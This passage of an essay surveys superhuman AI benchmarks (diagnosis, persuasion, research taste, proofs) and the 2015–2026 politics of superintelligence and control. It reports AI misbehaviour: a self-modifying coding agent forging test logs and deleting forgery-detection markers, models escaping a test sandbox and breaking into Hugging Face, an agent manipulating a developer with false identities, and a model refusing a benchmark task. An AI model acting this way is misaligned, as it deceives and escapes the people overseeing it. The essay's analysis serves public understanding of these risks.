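Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage says that shower gel is a "perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo. The question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A program that has learned the quirks of the answer key may outscore a careful reader on questions like this.

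Other choices raised the human score. On several tasks, the researchers used the majority answer of five workers. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. A program that scored lower than the majority might still have beaten every worker in the group.

The tests were also poor at picking out useful programs. ChatGPT, which millions of people were already using, scored 58% on a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects. Guessing gives 50% on that task, people got 100%, and the specialised programs got about 99%. The programs with superhuman scores were built for tests like these, and hardly anyone outside the field has heard of them.

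### Average and worst case

A machine can be better than people on average and still do much worse on particular tasks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines superintelligence partly by averages. In each category of tasks, the machine's average lead over a team of experts must be large compared with its standard error, for example at least twice as large. But the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so a smaller lead is enough when there are more tasks. Suppose the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. On 100 tasks, an average lead of 2 points would meet this condition, and if the leads follow a bell curve, the machine would do worse than the experts on about 42 of them.

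At the other extreme, *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls a machine superhuman only if it outperforms a person in at least one game and the person outperforms it in none.

The best Go programs easily meet the first kind of standard but have failed the second. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which played far above champion level. Their program let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounded the ring of stones KataGo had built. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The attacking program was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. People then learned the method, and a good amateur used it to beat leading programs repeatedly.

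KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, which stopped the original attack. But when researchers tested this and other defences in 2024, newly trained attacking programs beat all of them. These weaknesses hardly matter to someone who wants a strong practice partner, but they would matter a great deal in a program that guards a bank, because a thief can look for the one case it misjudges.

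### Very hard diagnoses

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which AI models act as a panel of doctors. The panel questions a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results come in. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

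In an earlier result, Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) put the accuracy of the company's system at up to 85%, more than four times that of experienced physicians. But The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that those physicians could not use books, search engines or colleagues. Park (2026), writing for the Korean site iNews24, gives the 2026 scores for physicians with and without reference materials.

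| Year | What the physicians could use | Physicians | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No books, search or colleagues | 20% | 85% |
| 2026 | No reference materials | 22% | 83% |
| 2026 | Textbooks and the internet | 36% | 83% |

The system's score hardly changed between the two years, but its lead over doctors fell from more than fourfold to 2.3-fold once they could look things up, as they do at work.

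The physicians were also generalists working alone, while a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. The gap was narrower on more typical emergency cases, 80% against 47%. Good specialists probably wouldn't close it completely, but nobody has tested them.

Microsoft also accounts for only part of the headline figure. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the study, notes that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that Microsoft's panel added to it.

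The study shows that the system works up difficult written cases much better than a general physician does alone. A real patient, though, may forget a symptom or refuse a test. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* reports that the researchers will next try the system on triage in a Boston hospital's emergency department.

### Fifty-six debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made much more effort to give AI strong human opponents. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare and to win. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a debater or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated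 chat did, and AI moved it by a further 4.6 points.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. Their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

But the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. For both people and machines, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

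So the AI was superhuman at supplying claims, but the experiment gives no evidence that it argued better sentence for sentence. Winning this way isn't unfair. A power loom also beats a weaver largely by speed, and a campaign using AI has no reason to slow it down. The advantage may be smaller in speech, because saying 294 words takes about two minutes.

AI also persuaded people to donate more money. After a text conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21.

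Much of this wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. At about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Choosing experiments

If machines could do AI research better than people, they might set off the feedback loop that Good described. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that work: deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. A separate coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the result. People and models each had 40 hours on one powerful chip.

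The test compared models with the best human attempt at each of eight tasks. The attempts came from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 counts as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the best of about three experts per task, though perhaps only slightly.

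The rate of progress depends on how you score the same runs. The leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final answers has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. Forecasting an intelligence explosion from these runs therefore requires deciding which measure matters.

The tasks also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. Opus 5.0 went from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. But the experts never tried the hidden version and might have done worse too. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

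Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had no new components either.

The models look worse on other tests of research judgment, partly because those tests treat researchers' own choices as correct. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals written from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026, and finds that models fall far behind on concrete approaches. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark scores agreement with experienced researchers' choices between proposals, though other researchers agree with those choices only about 77% of the time. A machine with better judgment than the whole field would do badly on both tests, because it would lose points whenever it was right and the field was wrong. TasteVal avoids this problem by running the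 experiments.

### Proofs

A proof of an open problem can be judged without a human score for comparison. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called that day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her.

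The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some answer satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because you can guess one value and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that once a few rules have to be broken, no fast method can tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold from those where hardly any can, unless many other famously hard problems also have fast methods. If he is right, the standard ways of finding a roughly best answer to many practical problems cannot be improved.

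The usual doubts about a superhuman score mostly don't apply here. The machine was competing against every mathematician who had tried the problem over 24 years, using any tools they liked. Khot had set the question long before the machine existed, and a proof covers every case. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, verified the argument, so readers don't have to trust the model that wrote it. They only have to check that the statement in Lean is the one Khot meant.

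The machine explained its work so badly that a human mathematician who wrote the same way would have trouble finding readers. Moshkovitz, in messages quoted on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, said she could not read the paper without help from AI. It centred on a "completely new bizarre code" unlike those that specialists had been using. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs.

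As rumours of the AI proof spread, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own first, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

A proof also says little about how often the machine succeeds, because a list of solved problems leaves out the failures.

More proofs followed in November. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A few days later OpenAI settled how fast one can multiply square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ steps for tables with *n* rows. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and many experts came to believe the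 limit was 2.

The limit is exactly 9/4. In October, OpenAI had found a method that reaches it, and it now proved that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more shocked by the proof, which he had expected to be nearly as hard as the greatest open problem in his field. The proof compares the method with every possible algorithm, including those that people and machines have yet to invent, so no successor will beat 9/4, however intelligent it is.

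### Scores and control

Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and the 2026 results support this description. None of these results measures whether people can control the machines. Microsoft's system would score 83% whether it ordered tests by itself or needed a doctor to approve each one.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, and its score leaves this out because they treated the refusal as missing data. Someone studying control would have examined the refusal first, but they were measuring skill, so their choice was reasonable. Leaving the task out for everyone also barely changes the result.

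They checked for cheating and found none in the final submissions of the newest models. They partly credit careful instructions and a test environment that made cheating difficult. Bostrom's warning about good behaviour during testing applies here too.

An AI's high score on a persuasion test may also give power to the companies that build it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns had equal access to the most persuasive AI, these companies could decide which positions it will argue for. The voters it is used to persuade would have no say in that decision.

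Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists would name two signs that it was time to panic: AI solving major mathematical problems and AI agents breaking out of containment. By September 2026 he thought both had happened, and he was impatient with colleagues who now said that nobody had ever doubted it.

He was right to be impatient, but the two signs measure different things. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person, yet it stops when its user closes the program. An agent that breaks out of a test environment must be good at finding a way out, but it may be worse than a competent programmer at everything else.

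## Superintelligence as a company goal and a political question, 2015 to 2026

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up investment firm, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book on the subject. That December he, Elon Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI, a laboratory intended to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

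Writers still discussed superintelligence mainly as a danger, and many engineers thought the warning silly. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk to web developers in Zagreb, compares the warning to the fear in 1945 that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists could check that fear by calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has comparable laws for intelligence. The speaker also said that Bostrom's argument had persuaded Musk, Stephen Hawking and many Silicon Valley investors, some of whom were by then funding the research.

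### An agency for superintelligence

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote about superintelligence as something their industry would probably build. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations, whereas Good had compared his machine with one clever person.

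In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an international authority to control superintelligence, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear plants. It would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and could restrict what the project released. Governments might also agree on a limit to how much AI could improve each year. The public would decide the outer limits on AI systems democratically, and users would decide the rest. The three men admitted that they had not yet worked out how the public would make its decisions.

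The best argument for this plan is that a company that takes the risk takes it on behalf of everyone else, so the company should not decide. The plan is also practical in one respect, because the largest projects need so many chips and so much electricity that inspectors can find them.

Altman and his colleagues also explained why they would not stop. They expected enormous benefits, and they thought stopping would be very hard because the technology was getting cheaper, more people were building it, and it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". The last reason is technological determinism, though the three people giving it were choosing to build the technology. They added that stopping would require something like a global surveillance regime, but their own plan would require one too. Inspectors who could hold every large project to a yearly limit could also hold it to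 a limit of zero, and falling costs would make either limit harder to enforce.

### The gentle singularity

Two years later Altman was much less worried, at least in public. His essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, and "takeoff" is AI researchers' word for the period when AI starts to improve itself. Altman expected the change to be gradual. He thought people would be amazed by each new ability and then get used to it, and that in the 2030s they would still love their families and swim in lakes.

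His plan for control had two steps. Companies would first solve the alignment problem, which he defined as guaranteeing that AI works towards what people collectively want in the long run. Then they would make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely, so that no person, company or country had too much of it. Society would set "broad bounds", and he hoped it would start discussing them soon. He no longer mentioned an international inspectorate.

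Altman's argument for calm is that people can correct their mistakes if change is gradual. He correctly noted that an exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind from any point on it. But he also described AI speeding up AI research, and robots building the factories that make more robots. If those loops raise the growth rate itself, progress will outpace the smooth curve he found reassuring.

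He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of self-improvement. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, described a system that had gone a little further, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with the researcher Jeff Clune. The agent reads its performance logs, proposes one change to its own code, makes the change and is tested again. It keeps the versions that work in an archive, even those that score worse than the versions they came from, because a worse version may lead to a better one later. After 80 generations, its score on a standard programming test had risen from 20% to 50%.

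The agent rewrote the code around its language model but did not change the model itself, so this was far from Good's intelligence explosion. The agent sometimes forged logs of tests it had not run. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the forgeries. They caught it because it could not alter their record of every change.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman's essay tried to convince people things would be fine when by default they plainly would not be. Altman was right about one forecast, that 2026 would bring systems that could work out new ideas, and the proofs of October 2026 went well beyond it. But the proofs had no bearing on the first step of his plan, on which the second depends.

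### Everyone's own superintelligence

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that each person should have a superintelligence and direct it towards what they value. He said that his rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output".

Zuckerberg's strongest point is that a superintelligence serving one company or government would give its owner an enormous advantage over everyone else, even if it always obeyed. If billions of people each had one, they could check one another. He also argued that societies have always made progress through people pursuing their own aims.

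But the plan works only if the user controls the machine. Zuckerberg imagined glasses that see what the wearer sees and software that knows its user deeply, and Meta would make both. The company would also decide how much of the underlying technology to release, since he wrote that safety would require care about what to open-source. The persuasion experiments of 2026 make this more than a theoretical worry, because a personal assistant as persuasive as the AI they tested would have far more chances to persuade its user.

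He also left out what happens when people want to harm each other. A superintelligence that helps everybody achieve their goals will help burglars too, unless someone else limits it.

### A subordinate machine

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed AI that would stay subordinate to people, have little autonomy, and mostly be limited to particular fields such as medicine or energy. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Microsoft would accept less capable AI in order to keep it under control.

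The reason Suleyman gave was that nobody he had met, whether developer, safety researcher or policy expert, could reassure him that people would be able to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. If the system kept improving, people would have to keep containing it forever. This is a good argument for narrow machines. People can test a diagnostic system on diagnoses, and it can work without dangerous skills unrelated to medicine.

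But much of the later improvement in his main example, the diagnostic system MAI-DxO, came from better general-purpose models. A narrow product can therefore contain a general model that somebody still has to control. Suleyman's list of humanist projects also includes an AI companion that would help anyone learn, work and feel supported, so not all of the projects are confined to one field.

He conceded that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely than his. Butler's professor would have recognised the difficulty.

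### Two calls to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked on the control problem for more than twenty years when he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that nobody would control a superintelligence built by present methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best argument concerns how engineers make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing down its aims, so they select for behaviour and get whatever aims happen to produce it. Evolution shaped people in much the same way. It favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that supply none, such as sucralose. Nobody could have predicted that from knowing only what evolution was selecting for. Yudkowsky and Soares expected a superintelligence's aims to differ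 at least as much from what its makers intended. They also expected it to be able to achieve those aims, and thought people would have no second attempt.

They wanted governments to stop the work by treaty and to watch every large collection of advanced chips. Their plan was close to the inspectorate OpenAI's founders had proposed, but with a much lower threshold.

In 2026 some AI systems that engineers had trained to succeed at tasks did so in ways nobody wanted, which supports the first half of the argument. In July OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a hacking test and went looking for material that would help them pass. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that in another test an Anthropic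 agent invented false identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code.

The second half is harder to test. OpenAI shut its models down, and nothing suggests that the models had plans beyond the test. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply, as Bostrom had argued, that a weak machine's behaviour proves little about a strong one's. That may be true, but it means that no amount of good behaviour by weak machines could count against their view, and this argument alone is not enough to support the certainty in their title.

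In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". People with widely differing views signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

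A person can sign the statement without believing that everyone will die, because it only puts the burden of proof on the builders. Two weeks later Suleyman, one of those builders, wrote that he knew of nobody who could meet that burden. The statement's weak point is its definition of superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody can tell in advance which project will produce such AI, so a law would have to limit something measurable, such as computing power. A law using this definition would also allow a machine that did mathematics and AI research better than anyone alive, provided it was bad at enough other things.

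### Normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected this way of thinking in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant that people can remain in control of AI through the same kinds of institutions that control other technologies, and that its effects will take decades to unfold. A normal technology can still be important, and they counted electricity and the internet as examples.

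Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is how slowly people change their organisations. The first factories to use electricity often put one large motor where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread in the same way, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

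They also thought that writers on superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. They argued that people are powerful mostly because of their tools, and that AI will be one of those tools. Controlling AI would therefore mean auditing and monitoring systems, giving each only the access it needs, and installing something to stop it when it fails. They expected this to make up a growing share of human work. The minders of the self-acting mule had done similar work, supervising a machine that Ure had expected to replace them.

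They also argued that making the model well behaved cannot be enough, because a model often lacks the context to tell a good use from a bad one. If someone asks for a persuasive email, the request may not show whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster. The people who run email systems are better placed to stop the fraud.

To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that others could check. They expected few important mental tasks to be like chess, where machines far outperform people. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments count against the second prediction, though not decisively. Changing people's minds about a policy is different from getting them to act against their own interests, and the AI's lead over the debaters depended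 on its speed. Persuading people to give money away is a little closer to what the prediction described, and the AI beat professionals at that too. Mathematics has turned out to be much more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

Their argument about slow adoption has held up better. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. But adoption is fastest inside the AI companies, which understand the tools, can rearrange their own work in weeks, and don't have patients to protect as hospitals do. Slow adoption in hospitals will therefore not delay a feedback loop that runs mainly through AI research.

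Ordinary controls work only when somebody installs them properly, and a company in a hurry may not. In the case of the break-in at Hugging Face, the test environment had a security flaw that better engineering would have closed, which seems to support the case for normal technology. But the company that left the flaw open employs some of the best-informed people in the world on this subject.

### The singularity in the present tense

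In a podcast released a few days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added that he had been waiting for it his whole life and thought it would be "awesome for the world", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Musk agreed that it had come, arguing that AI was already superhuman at many things, though the same was true of the machines in a Victorian cotton mill. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred to talk of "the AI exponential".

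Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney gave the fullest reply, making three objections in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). First, a language model cannot improve itself, because its internal numbers are fixed once training ends. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unchanged afterwards. Second, a model has no goals of its own, since people have to supply them and the surrounding software has to keep feeding them back in. Third, there is no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could overtake people.

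The first objection is true of the models, but Good's machine only had to design a better machine, not alter itself. A person who cannot rewire his own brain may still design a computer. The important question is how much of the design work machines do. Riemer and Peter make a stronger point about this when they add that every improvement still takes place inside a process that people start. Axios likewise reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres.

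The intelligence explosion had not begun by Good's standard, because in 2026 the best models far surpassed people only in some intellectual activities. Vinge's standard is looser than Riemer and Peter suggest, because one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was a person closely linked to a computer. A mathematician who directs a team of AI agents might qualify, so human involvement does not rule out a singularity in Vinge's sense.

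A machine can do damage without having goals of its own, as Wiener's bottle factory does. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), fairly distinguished two parts of what people mean by the singularity. He accepted that escaping from the test environment was one part, but said the other, in which AI sets its own goals and sustains itself, "didn't happen at all".

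Riemer and Peter also thought that describing the models as rogue agents excused the engineers who had failed to contain them. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, had argued more generally that talk of AI deciding and acting diverts attention from the organisations that build and use it. He classed language models with chess programs as tools for a single domain, and compared them to parrots that repeat words according to statistical rules. That description has aged badly, because language models now prove theorems nobody had proved before. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on it, since an owner is answerable for a machine however clever it is.

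In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told bankers and finance officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here" (Clark, 2026, speech printed in *Import AI 477*). He thought AI was about to reverse the long decline in what each researcher produces. His evidence included AI's contributions to famous mathematical problems, drugs that AI had largely designed, and laboratories that AI could operate remotely. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

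The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, and the mathematics is much better evidence. But Clark used "singularity" in a milder sense than Vinge did. He defined it as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, which is closer to the remark about accelerating progress in Ulam's memoir of von Neumann. Although Clark quoted Vinge's line that "our models must be discarded", he used economic models to tell his listeners what to expect.

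Marcus complained that none of the company heads had defined what they meant, and Altman's usage supports the complaint. In June 2025 he said humanity was past the event horizon, and in July 2026 he said it was in the singularity. In December he said that we were "on the eve" of it, according to the Newsweek report *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). If the singularity were a measurable event, he would not have moved it back into the future while AI was improving so quickly.

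Marcus also said that people could "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and that mainly greed stopped them. He saw this as a reason to think that technology had not escaped human control. But if greed reliably stops people from shutting it off, their ability to do so is not much use.

### Who forecast best

Company leaders profit from exciting forecasts, so it is reasonable to doubt them. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, tested how much doubt is warranted by comparing forecasts made over the previous 18 months with what had happened. He found that nearly everyone had expected too little.

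The public and the superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) were furthest off. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also included his own errors. Although he was more bullish than most, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, and it had scored 94% by September.

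This counts against dismissing the companies' statements as advertising. It also differs from the earlier history of the subject, when Good and many others expected machines to advance sooner than they did. But company leaders, unlike other forecasters, see unreleased models and can help make a forecast come true by spending more money.

Todd's figures also bear on Vinge's version of the singularity, in which nobody can predict what comes next. The people closest to the work made fairly accurate forecasts, so the future was at least partly predictable to some. Most forecasters did badly, however, which might seem to support Clark and Altman. None of the forecasts concerned whether people will be able to control the machines, and someone could predict every test score correctly and still be wrong about that.

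Both sides of the argument over whether AI is a normal technology can cite AI revenue as evidence. It grew faster than professional forecasters thought likely, but $100 billion a year is still less than a thousandth of what the world produces.

### Asking to go slower

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort experts' views by what they expect superintelligence to do. Some expect that the first country or company to build it will dominate the others. Others expect it to escape control and destroy or disempower humanity. A third group expects it to take over much of people's work without overturning the political order. The first two groups largely agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about whether its owners will be able to control it. This disagreement matters for policy because someone who expects the winner to stay in control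 has a strong reason to hurry.

By 2026 many of the people developing AI wanted to slow down. On 28 July, three days after Altman's podcast, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, was amused by the figure and agreed with a critic that it had no visible basis. He also reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said alarmed people keep building AI because competition gives each company a reason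 to continue.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training. He opposed a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

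The wait would interfere little with ordinary progress, but it would rule out hyperbolic growth, in which the time between steps keeps shrinking. If a company needs six months to produce each generation of models, a 90-day wait would stretch that to nine months at most, a delay rivals could tolerate. But if AI cut the work to a week, the company could still produce only about four generations a year, or about five with a 60-day wait. OpenAI's founders had suggested a yearly limit on capability in 2023, but inspectors can count days much more easily than they can measure capability.

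The rule has a gap, because it limits the number of steps but not their size. Someone would also have to decide when a model is "much stronger", and a company could avoid the wait by releasing many slightly stronger models.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies were asking for rules that would suit them. The charge deserves an answer because a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can easily pay for evaluators and risk assessments, and a new rival may not be able to. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, had already accused the industry's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who could make it safe.

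But the plan would place its heaviest burdens on the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own company, Anthropic, whose training runs a government could block. Whether the rules protect the public or the companies will depend on details such as who appoints the evaluators and where the thresholds are set. The request also undermines the claim of inevitability, because if governments can slow the work when its leaders ask them to, its speed has never depended on technology alone.

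The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that people should be arguing about self-improvement. The July break-in at Hugging Face gives him some support, since the models responsible did not need to improve themselves first. A law that covered only the automation of AI research would not cover that kind of accident. Others consider an intelligence explosion urgent. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) cites a forecast that one will begin in 2027. jefftk went back to Good's paper the day after attending a protest for AI regulation.

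On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use that role to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and accidents.

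Hardly anyone will object to the principle, partly because it does not specify which humans should be in control. A company that uses an obedient machine to sway an election still satisfies it. Burnham's provisions on disclosure and independent checks would help voters more, since they would let outsiders find out what the company was doing.

A week later Altman himself asked for limits. He called himself a natural accelerationist, but said he was not very confident that AI could be allowed to fully improve itself without something going wrong for people. He wanted governments to restrict "how fast and how far that is allowed to go", and to keep AI from getting so far ahead of people that they could no longer understand it or predict the future well, which is in effect how Vinge defined a singularity.
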